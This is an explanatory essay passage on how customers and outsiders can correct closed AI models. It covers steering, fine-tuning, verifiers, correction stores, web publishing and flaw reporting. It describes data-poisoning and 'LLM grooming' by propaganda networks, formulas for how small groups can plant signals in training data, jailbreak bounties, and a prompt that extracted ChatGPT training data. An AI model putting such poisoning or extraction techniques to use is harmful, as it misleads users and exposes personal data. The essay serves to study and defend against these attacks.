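OpenAI's newest models give customers less access to log-probabilities than GPT-3.5 did. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol (a cheaper model released on 29 September 2026) always reason, so OpenAI does not return their log-probabilities. A customer who wants log-probabilities has to use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna without reasoning, which may reduce accuracy by more than proxy-tuning would increase it.

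Access to token probabilities has also been unreliable on models that allow it. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, developers tested several models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned the five most likely tokens, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned server errors when a developer asked for more than one. A later request to GPT-5.4 for the 20 most likely tokens succeeded, but the same request to its smaller version failed.

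Of the other large owners, Anthropic launched its API without token probabilities, and Google has offered them only for a few top tokens on some Gemini models. None of these APIs gives customers the full set of scores that proxy-tuning needs to steer free text. At most, a customer could steer a choice between a few fixed options, as Liu and colleagues did.

The 2024 attacks explain only part of this. They led OpenAI and Google to restrict the combination of features that exposed the full logits, but the later rule against log-probabilities on reasoning models may have a different cause. A developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces that rule to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI doesn't give a reason for it in its guide, but it may be that rivals can use token probabilities to train imitations, or that the probabilities are harder to interpret when they depend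 on reasoning the customer can't see.

### Fine-tuning on the owner's servers

Hosted fine-tuning avoids the problem of missing scores because the owner does the training. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies questions with the answers it wants, and training makes those answers more likely. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies questions and a program that grades the model's attempts.

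Training of this kind is good at teaching a model how to answer. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics solutions that put the final answer after four hash signs, and over 99.7% of the proxy-tuned models' answers then did the same. They also found that the tokens general chat training affected most were mainly words that set the style or introduced a step of reasoning. A company that needs thousands of reports in an unusual format could therefore use fine-tuning instead of sending a long list of formatting rules with every request.

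OpenAI is closing hosted fine-tuning in stages. On 2 July 2026 it stopped accepting new training jobs from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can still train until 6 January 2027. However, OpenAI retires a tuned model together with its base model, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions all shut down on 14 January. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 in early January will have little more than a week to use the result, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

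Customers already had few models to choose from. A customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, another forum discussion, says supervised training was available only for versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement training only for o4-mini. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1. The changes to GPT-4.1's weights won't work in a different model, so customers will have to recreate the tuned behaviour with prompts or move elsewhere.

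Tessl, a company that sells tools for checking AI-written code, reported after OpenAI's announcement that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Customers should check which versions these services cover, because when Amazon introduced fine-tuning for Claude in 2024, it offered only Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its generation. A tuned version of an old, small model may do worse than the owner's latest model with a good prompt. Customers can also fine-tune an open model on rented hardware, which lets them decide how long it stays in service.

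### Steering a model's activations

A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to a model's activations. One way to make one is to run the model on two sets of texts, such as formal and informal letters, and subtract the average activations for one set from those for the other.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. They average (0.3, 0.9) on formal letters and (0.8, 0.1) on informal ones, so the vector for formality is (−0.5, 0.8). The model is about to start a letter, and its activations are (1.0, 0.2). Adding the vector at a strength of 2 gives:

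(1.0, 0.2) + 2 × (−0.5, 0.8) = (0, 1.8)

If this is the last layer and the two activations are the logits for "Hi" and "Dear", the probability of "Dear" rises from 31% to 86%. In a real model, the vector has thousands of numbers and usually acts on a middle layer, so its effect on the answer is harder to predict.

Researchers can also take the direction from a feature that a sparse autoencoder finds. In May 2024, Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and let the public try the modified model for a day, during which it kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. The same year, Anthropic ran a limited trial of an API that let selected outsiders adjust features themselves.

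Anthropic's own tests showed why such an API is hard to sell as a precise control. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues adjusted 29 features related to social bias. Moderate adjustments could change the model's answers without much damage to its general abilities, but larger ones did more damage. Some features also had effects that their names didn't suggest. For example, one that appeared to represent awareness of gender bias also changed the model's scores for age bias.

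Other services have given users access to the internals of open models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, launched Ember in December 2024. Its customers could search for features in Meta's Llama models by description and turn them up or down through an API. Researchers can also read and change a model's activations with NNsight, a free programming library. They can run the same code on their own computer or send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded American service that keeps large open models running on shared hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues describe both in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024).

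These services help people who can't afford the hardware for a very large model. They do not provide access to any model whose owner keeps the weights private. However, NDIF shows that many outsiders can run experiments on a model's internals without each receiving a copy, so an owner could in principle offer the same arrangement for a closed model.

### How much customers lose without internals

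*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering through a model's internals with simpler methods. The researchers asked two open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, to follow ordinary instructions while including a given concept. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that expressed the concept but ignored the instruction would fail.

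Prompting had the highest average score, 0.894, compared with 0.741 for the best fine-tuning method and 0.165 for sparse autoencoders. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger one, probably because larger models follow instructions better. That is encouraging for customers of leading closed models, which are far more capable than either of these two.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. A feature that becomes active when the model reads about a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. When they kept only features with a clear effect on the output, steering with sparse autoencoders improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. This weakens the case against sparse autoencoders, but even with that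 improvement they would still score well below prompting on *AxBench*.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a better way to train steering vectors, which came closer to prompting but did not generally outperform it. More importantly for customers, when users wrote messages designed to get round a ban on a subject, the trained vectors withstood these attacks better than a prompt did. A customer that can't reach the model's activations therefore lacks this stronger defence against users who have a reason to break its rules. It also lacks a useful way to monitor the model, since *AxBench* found that methods that read activations were the best at detecting whether a concept was present.

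For the charity, none of these methods improves on writing the new income limit in the system prompt. Proxy-tuning would need scores that the API doesn't return, and fine-tuning would have to be repeated whenever the limit changed. A steering vector might make the assistant talk more about income limits, but would be a poor way to teach it one exact figure.

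## Correcting answers after the model has given them

A customer can also rewrite the finished answer, choose among several attempts, or compare the answer with a list of known mistakes. These methods need only the model's text output, so they can be used even when the owner doesn't share token probabilities or allow fine-tuning.

### Training a model to rewrite answers

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a small model to improve the answers of larger ones. They gathered answers from open models such as Vicuna and Llama 2. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators then revised these according to written principles, keeping any answer that already met them. Training the corrector means minimising:

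L = −E[log μ(y_c | y_o, x)]

Here x is the user's question, y_o is the original answer and y_c is the improved one. μ(y_c | y_o, x) is the probability that the corrector writes the improved answer given the question and the original answer, and E averages over the training examples. The loss falls as this probability rises, for example from 0.69 at 50% to 0.11 at 90%. Training began with a warm-up on examples in which the answer stayed the same, so the corrector learned to copy answers before learning what to change.

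The corrector can work with any model because it only reads text. Ji and colleagues tried it on 11, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The 7-billion-parameter version of the corrector raised helpfulness by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. The research summary lists 68.9% for helpfulness, but that figure matches the average for two other tests, empathy and reasoning. Truthfulness rose by only 4.0% on average and fell by 1.2% for GPT-4. The corrector can make an answer kinder, fuller or safer, but it has no source of facts beyond its own training.

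Customers of a strong model could also take the simpler option of having it criticise and revise its own answers. When GPT-4 did this, helpfulness rose by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% for Aligner, though Aligner improved harmlessness more (26.9% against 15.3%). All these models are old, so the results are weak evidence of what a small corrector could add to a leading model today.

Aligner also has to wait for the complete answer before correcting it, which *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) identifies as a significant delay before the user sees the first word. A successor, *Stream Aligner* (2025), corrects one sentence at a time. The large model then continues from the corrected text, so an early mistake is less likely to affect the rest of the answer. This requires prefilling, which Claude Fable 5.1 and its successors do not allow.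 A customer could instead paste the corrected sentences into a new request and ask for the next one, but would pay for a separate call for each sentence.

### Sampling several answers and checking them

The customer's software can ask the model the same question several times instead of rewriting an answer. A checker passes or fails each answer, and the user sees the first one that passes. The checker can be a program, a person or another model.

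Suppose 70% of a model's answers are good, and the checker passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 answers, it passes 63 good ones and 6 bad ones. The share of passed answers that are good is:

63 / (63 + 6) = 91%

Each answer has a 69% chance of passing. The chance that four answers all fail is 0.31⁴, or about 1%, so at least one of the four passes about 99% of the time. The service can send questions where all four fail to a person.

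Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the improvement "verifier gain". In this example it is 21 percentage points (91% minus 70%). They tested 144 pairings of an answering model with a checking model, allowing up to ten attempts per question, and found that verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

Extra samples make it more likely that an answer passes the checker, but they don't make the passed answers more reliable. The calculation assumes that the model has the same 70% chance of being right on every question. If some questions are harder than others, extra samples can make the passed answers less reliable. Suppose the model always gets 70% of questions right and always gets the other 30% wrong. With one sample per question, 91% of passed answers are right. With four, the checker has four chances to pass a wrong answer to each hard question,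 and does so 59% of the time, so only 80% of the answers that users see are right.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a limited set of tests, then ran a much more thorough set. Some programs that passed the first set failed the second. Once the researchers counted the harm from these faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts used no compute. Problems that needed many attempts tended to be harder, and faulty solutions to them were more likely to pass the limited tests. If a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

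### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A checker that passes only 20% of bad answers may be hard to find, especially if the model checks its own work. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked six small open models questions about medical images, then had each model check its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models passed 71.0% of their wrong answers. At that rate, the checker in the example would pass 63 good answers and about 21 bad ones out of every 100 answers, so only 75% of the passed answers would be good. The share of answers passed would rise from 69% to 84%, and a customer who watched only that figure would think the service had improved.

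All six models were lenient, and they accepted their own wrong answers even more readily than other models' wrong answers, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again produced the same error, or a compatible one, in 79% of cases. Jin and colleagues had more success when they turned the disagreement between two answers into a narrow question about the image and asked the model that question without revealing either answer.

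A different model may be a better checker, depending on how far its errors overlap with the first model's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, 4% of false claims get past both models. A correlation of 0.25 doubles this to 8%. A perfect correlation raises it to 20%, and the second model then catches none of the first one's errors.

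Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same claims. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but made little difference to how often they shared errors. With one way of reading the models' activations, the rate of shared errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%.

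Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit. Across 37 models, checking helped least when a model judged its own answers and most when it judged answers from another model family. Their checkers judged answers other models had written, which is closer to a customer's situation than two models judging a fixed list of claims.

A checker bought from another company may still make the same errors as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between the models. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), checkers reject a weak model's mistakes more reliably than a strong model's, because a weak model's mistakes often include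 obvious faults such as self-contradiction. Customers of a leading model therefore have a harder time catching its errors, even though it makes fewer of them.

Customers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept a claim and its opposite, they must share an error. But this check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent. A program that compares a quoted price with the official price list is a much safer checker than a second model, because it doesn't depend on what either model learned.

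### Keeping a store of corrections

When the customer already knows the right answer, its software can look it up. For example, a bus company that has raised the age limit for child fares from 16 to 18 can keep the new rule in a store of corrections that its software checks before sending an answer.

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, which corrects a large model's answers using two small models. The first is a classifier that estimates, for each stored correction, the probability that it applies to the user's question. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, the second model answers the question using that correction. Otherwise the user gets the large model's answer. The customer can add a correction without retraining anything, and in one test SERAC handled 75 corrections at once almost as well as a few.

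In-context knowledge editing (IKE) instead puts the correction in the large model's prompt, along with examples. Some state a new fact, some apply it to a reworded question, and some show a neighbouring fact that should stay the same.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing on Black-box Large Language Models*, compared these methods with their own, postEdit, which works on the finished answer. It finds the stored correction most similar to the question, and a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B then either edits the answer or leaves it unchanged. The table gives their results for ChatGPT, scored out of 100. The first three scores measure whether the answer contained the right fact, and the last measures how much of the original wording survived.

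| Method | Same question as the correction | Reworded question | Question that the correction should not affect | Original wording kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction in the prompt, no examples | 85.2 | 86.7 | 63.8 | 20.4 |
| IKE | 94.2 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 22.0 |
| SERAC | 95.4 | 87.4 | 96.1 | 56.4 |
| postEdit | 96.8 | 94.7 | 99.4 | 92.7 |

A plain prompt scored low partly because the test used invented facts, such as a French actor being Italian. A model may accept a genuine update more easily. PostEdit also keeps the corrections with the customer, while IKE sends them to the model's owner, which could matter if the corrections are confidential.

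### How far a correction should reach

The bus company's correction should change the answer to "Does my 16-year-old pay full fare?" and the total price for a parent with two teenagers. It should not change an answer about child fares on trains. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "scope" for the set of questions that a correction should affect.

SERAC's main source of error was deciding whether a correction applied to a question. The classifier that made this decision was right 98.5% of the time on questions that clearly matched a correction, but only 85.5% of the time when seeing the link took some reasoning. The model that wrote the corrected answers was right on 98.7% of those harder questions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a fast classifier, which converts each sentence separately into a list of numbers, may not reliably distinguish sentences that differ only in a figure, such as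 105,000 and 111,000 deaths. A slower classifier that reads the question and the correction together did better. This is a good reason to use the slower kind, or a program that compares the numbers directly, when storing prices, ages or dates.

A correction that applies to more of the questions it should can also change answers it should leave alone. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies software that chooses which examples to put in the prompt. An earlier system, trained only to make the model give the new fact, left 41.0% of neighbouring facts unchanged. The paper's own system, which was also penalised in training for changing those facts, left 63.4% unchanged, and the model gave the new fact 91.1% of the time. More than a third still changed, though the test used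 Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model.

Correcting one fact can also require changes to related facts, which *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls ripple effects. The editing methods it tested often failed to make these changes, and a simple method that put the correction in the prompt did best.

The hardest questions combine several facts. To price a trip for a parent and a 16-year-old, the model has to decide whether the teenager counts as a child, find the teenager's fare and add it to the parent's. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) represents such a question as a chain of facts, where replacing one may change all the later ones. Searching the store for the original question might not find the age rule. MeLLo, a method from *MQuAKE* (2023), has the model split the question into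 simpler ones and checks each provisional answer against the store. This works through an ordinary API but takes several calls.

Even with better software, the company has to decide which cases a correction covers. If the new age limit does not apply to season tickets bought before the change, someone has to write that into the correction.

### Reordering a feed without the platform's help

Outsiders can also correct the output of closed systems that don't write text. The social network X uses a private algorithm to choose and order the posts in each user's feed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed that order without X's cooperation. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, writes that their browser extension worked "much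 like an ad blocker".

An earlier version of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the design in detail. The extension intercepted the feed and sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model scored political posts for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties. It flagged any post with at least four. The extension then showed the user the reordered feed. This took about three seconds when the feed first opened.

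The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with unchanged feeds, some participants spent seven days with flagged posts moved down, and others spent them with extra flagged posts added. Control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Moving flagged posts down made these feelings 2.11 points warmer than in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Adding extra flagged posts made them 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation, but both intervals come close to zero, and the study did not establish how long the effects last.

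*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, also found a small effect. It tested five ways of changing feeds on X, Facebook and Reddit, with 9,386 people over six months. On average, the changes narrowed the gap between participants' feelings towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 points out of 100, and lowered a broader index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, so a correction can improve one measure while worsening another.

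### Who gets the corrected answer

The extension changed feeds only in participants' desktop browsers. It couldn't change them on phones, where most people use social media, and everyone else on the platforms kept the usual ranking. Stray and colleagues expect the effect to be larger if the platforms themselves made the change, partly because people would then have a reason to post different things.

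Correctors, checkers and stores of corrections help only people whose answers pass through the customer's software. The charity can store the new income limit and have its software check every answer about that benefit, correcting the old figure or sending the question to an adviser. This would protect the woman even if the model ignored the charity's system prompt. People who use the model elsewhere could still get the old figure until the owner corrects the model, whether by choice or after a legal claim.

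## Changing later versions through public data

People who never use a model can still affect its answers, because owners train their models on public text and connect many of them to web search. Someone who corrects a web page may change the answers a model gives other people, without buying access or asking the owner.

The correction can reach a model quickly through web search or more slowly through training data. When a model searches the web, software adds text from the pages it finds to the prompt, so a new page can affect answers as soon as the search service indexes it, often within days. A page can influence a later version's weights only if the owner collects it before that version's knowledge cutoff, keeps it and trains on it.

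### Pages that a model finds by searching

Suppose a hospital moves its walk-in clinic, but a chatbot keeps sending patients to the old address. The hospital wants chatbots to find and cite its new page. Businesses want the same for their pages, and consultants now sell them advice on this as "generative engine optimisation".

Much of the research gives a model a fixed set of pages, rewrites one of them and measures how prominent it becomes in the answer. A page is more prominent when the sentences citing it are longer and appear earlier. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) compares rewriting methods such as adding statistics, simplifying the language and adopting a more authoritative tone.

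These tests assume that the search has already found the page. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, studied live services instead. For 90 days they asked small models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about American internet providers and specialised business software, and collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. The table gives their results from the internet provider questions for four features that consultants often recommend.

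| Feature of the page | Difference in citations, comparing pages across websites | Difference in citations, comparing pages of the same website |
|---|---|---|
| Block of frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data for search engines | +7.5% | −5.3% |

None of the differences within a website was statistically significant. The features seemed to work in comparisons between websites because they are more common on sites that models cite often for other reasons.

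Pages that more closely matched the questions people ask were cited more often. Among pages on the same website, citations were 15.5% higher for each standard deviation increase in how closely a page's best paragraph matched a question, and 14.1% higher for the same increase in how closely its title matched. The hospital should therefore prefer a title like "Where is the walk-in clinic?" to "Service reconfiguration update".

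Even so, page features explained only 2.8% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website. To look for other explanations, Chen and Koudas sent the questions through OpenAI's API, which lists the pages each search returns. Every page ChatGPT cited was on those lists. It consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its list but only 3.5% of those in 11th to 20th place. How often and how high a page appeared in these searches explained 32% of the variation. Google rankings are a poor guide to which pages appear, since 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50.

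The results also varied between runs. ChatGPT wrote new search queries each time, and two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 15% of their cited pages. The hospital would need to repeat its check many times before concluding that its page was working.

These findings are associations from commercial questions, and Chen and Koudas did not measure how soon a new page is first cited. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists more basic obstacles, including faulty code, useful text that gets cut off, and content that doesn't address what the user wanted to know. Putting the new address near the top of the page in ordinary text would avoid most of these problems.

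What a model learned in training still affects its answers when it searches the web. Among websites at the same position in the search results, those that ChatGPT's model could already name without searching had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. In 46% of cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the user had not, none of the pages it cited named that brand.

### Publishing in bulk for chatbots

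In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a group of websites, now known as the Pravda network, that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network has over 190 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into training data than to attract readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

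NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots in 2025 and reported that they repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. The audit in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found a much lower rate. In April 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions based on false claims. They put each question to each chatbot four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, for 416 answers in total. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but just four of these used the site to support a false claim.

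The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for failing to separate answers that endorsed a claim from those that flagged it as false. They attributed the citations they found to data voids, subjects on which reputable sources have published little. Almost all the citations came in reply to narrow questions about details the mainstream press had not covered.

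Thirteen questions on one day can't establish a reliable rate, but the audit is good evidence against the claim that the network had generally corrupted chatbots' answers. It is weaker evidence that the network has failed, because a publisher can look for data voids and fill them on purpose. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this, and a commentary in Lawfare makes a similar argument. Whether or not the publisher fills the voids on purpose, the remedy is for a reliable source to write about the neglected subject first.

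### How large a group has to be

One page among billions is unlikely to change what a model learns. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a coordinated group would have to be to do so.

Their simplest case concerns a classifier, such as a model that a freelancing platform trains to label CVs by skill. The members of the group all add the same harmless mark, called a signal, to their CVs and attach the same label. They succeed if the trained model then gives that label to other CVs with the mark. Their success rate S(α) has a guaranteed minimum:

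S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ − ε / (1 − ε)

Here α is the group's share of the people who supply the data, and ξ is an upper limit on the share of ordinary CVs that already carry the signal. Δ measures the competition from other labels. It is the largest gap, across all CVs with the signal, between the probability of the most likely label in the ordinary data and the probability of the group's label. ε measures how far the model falls short of the best possible classifier for its training data.

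Suppose one person in a thousand joins the group (α = 0.001), at most one ordinary CV in 10,000 has the signal (ξ = 0.0001), the competition is as strong as it can be (Δ = 1), and the model is nearly ideal (ε = 0.01). Then:

S(α) ≥ 1 − 999 × 1 × 0.0001 − 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.89

This tiny group would succeed at least 89% of the time. If the signal were ten times as common, this minimum would fall below zero and guarantee nothing, though the group might still succeed. In 2024, Hardt and colleagues corrected how ε enters the formula, so some later papers print a different version. The versions agree when ε is zero.

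Experiments by Hardt and colleagues fitted the theory. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times on almost 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform. The group achieved near-perfect success by altering fewer than 100 CVs. When members could change their CVs but not the labels, they needed to alter a few hundred. The thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for music, where adding a song to many playlists made a model recommend it more, while changing one playlist had little effect.

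Members of real groups sometimes misapply instructions. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) simulated this and found that, in the worst cases, such mistakes cut a group's success from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group making up 0.25% of the population, with 10% of its members making mistakes, did better than a group twice as large with 40% making them.

A group that wants to correct a fact can't choose a rare signal, so its task is harder than the theory's best case. Patients ask about the clinic in ordinary words, and old pages already contain an answer. Suppose 90 pages in the training data give the clinic's old address and 10 give the new one. A classifier that followed the majority would give the old address until the hospital's supporters had added more than 80 pages with the new one. If they instead persuaded publishers to update 41 of the old pages, the new address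 would lead by 51 to 49. A language model does not simply count pages, but updating an old page still removes support for the wrong address and adds support for the right one.

### Evidence from Wikipedia and state media

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) tested the slow route with a real campaign. Volunteers had made 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia pages, adding sourced information about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians.

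The researchers first paired 36 of the edited sections with other sections from the same articles, and estimated which had the most influence on how Llama 3.1 8B handled a question. For questions about animal welfare, 68% of the sections ranked in the top five were edited ones. For other questions about the same companies and people, the figure was 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on 118 edited sections and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. In all five runs, the ten texts with the most influence on how the model handled animal welfare questions were edited sections.

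In a third test, they trained one model on the edits alone. Its perplexity on animal welfare text fell from 11.9 to 8.4, which means it predicted the text better. The research summary describes this text as held out from training, but the account of the method suggests the model had trained on it.

In the tests, text about animal welfare affected how a model handled that subject, as expected when such text makes up half or all of the fine-tuning data. Brazilek and colleagues estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a leading model, but they base this on the sizes of full training sets, while the fine-tuning used 236 short texts. They also measured how well models predict text, not what a chatbot tells its users. They disclose ties to animal welfare organisations. Their most practical finding is that edits with specific commitments, names and dates ranked high more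 consistently than brief statements of a politician's position.

Evidence on commercial models concerns publishers with far more text, such as state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined training experiments with audits of commercial models, and concluded that government control of the media already affects models through their training data. In the audits, models answered the same questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. That difference could have other causes, so the conclusion also depends on the training experiments. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media supply a substantial share of the web data in several languages with little text online, with the highest share, 17.8%, in Uyghur.

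### A route open to everyone

A propaganda network can publish web pages without anyone's permission, just as a hospital can, and may have more money to do it. A chatbot's users rarely know whose text influenced an answer. Wikipedia keeps a public record of edits and lets other editors reverse them, but most websites have no such check. Rival campaigns may also interfere with one another. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) shows that groups acting on the same classifier can strengthen or weaken each other's signals, depending on their sizes and how closely their goals align.

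Owners have good reason to filter the data they collect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a small number of malicious documents can alter a model's behaviour, and that this number barely grows with the size of the model or its training data. TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network and other blacklisted sites from their training data, and knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered out state propaganda this way. Owners can also use differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one record. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines how this makes collective action harder.

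Filtering weakens the objection that propagandists can also use this method, but it lets the owner decide whose corrections count. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a filter has removed their page, while someone who reports a flaw to the owner can at least ask for a reply. The lack of accountability is most troubling when a campaign promotes contested opinions or hides who is behind it. It matters much less when a hospital publishes its address under its own name, because anyone can check the address and complain if it is wrong.

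The charity can publish a page that answers claimants' question in the words they use and gives the new income limit, its start date and a link to the official source. It can also ask other websites to update the old figure. Chatbots that search the web may then give the right limit to people who have never heard of the charity, and later models may learn it in training. The charity can't control or predict either effect, so it should keep the new limit in its own assistant's system prompt.

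## Getting the owner to correct the model

Only the owner can change a closed model for everyone. An outsider can report a fault privately, publish it, bring a legal claim or ask a regulator to step in. An owner that agrees to act still decides whether to retrain the model, edit the instructions it sends with each request, add a filter or withdraw the model. Retraining may take months to reach users, while an edited instruction or a new filter can take effect within a day.

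### Reporting a flaw in private

Software companies have handled outsiders' reports of security holes for decades. A researcher who finds one tells the company, gives it time to fix the problem (often 90 days) and then publishes the details. Many companies pay for these reports through bug bounty programmes. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI needs a similar system for a wider class of problems, which the paper calls flaws. These include security holes and biased, false or dangerous answers.

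Flaws in AI models are harder to report than software bugs. A bug usually appears whenever someone repeats the same steps, but a model's answers vary, so a useful report needs a failure rate as well as an example. People may also disagree about whether an answer is a flaw. A prompt that defeats one model's safety training often works on other companies' models too, and the person who finds it may not know whom to tell.

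Longpre and colleagues propose three changes. Researchers would follow agreed rules for testing and report flaws on a standard form that records the model's version, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it breaks. Owners would accept reports of every kind of flaw and promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. A shared centre would pass each report to all the companies it might concern. Longpre and colleagues didn't test these changes, so they can't show how many more flaws owners would repair.

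Early bounty programmes were much narrower. OpenAI's, launched in April 2023, excluded problems with the content of its models' answers, saying they were not discrete bugs it could fix directly. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) that worked across many dangerous subjects. Neither offer covered ordinary factual mistakes.

Little public data exists on how often private reports lead to repairs, so the evidence comes mostly from individual cases. Owners have acted on flaws that exposed their own secrets. For example, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues showed how to extract part of a model.

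Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported a different leak in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word for ever, it sometimes reproduced training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August 2023 and published 90 days later. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT was treating such requests as a possible breach of its terms. The researchers pointed out that blocking the prompt does not fix the underlying weakness, the model's memorisation of the text.

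### Naming companies in public

Publishing an audit puts pressure on an owner that might ignore a private report. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software that classifies people in photographs as male or female. Their 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries were better balanced by gender and skin colour than earlier collections. The software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. According to WGBH's *Addressing gender and racial bias in facial recognition technology* (2018), the error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% for Microsoft's software and about 35% for both IBM's and Face++, which is made by the Chinese company Megvii.

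The researchers borrowed their disclosure method from computer security. In December 2017 they sent the three companies the results without company names, and in February 2018 they published the names. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two took just over six months.

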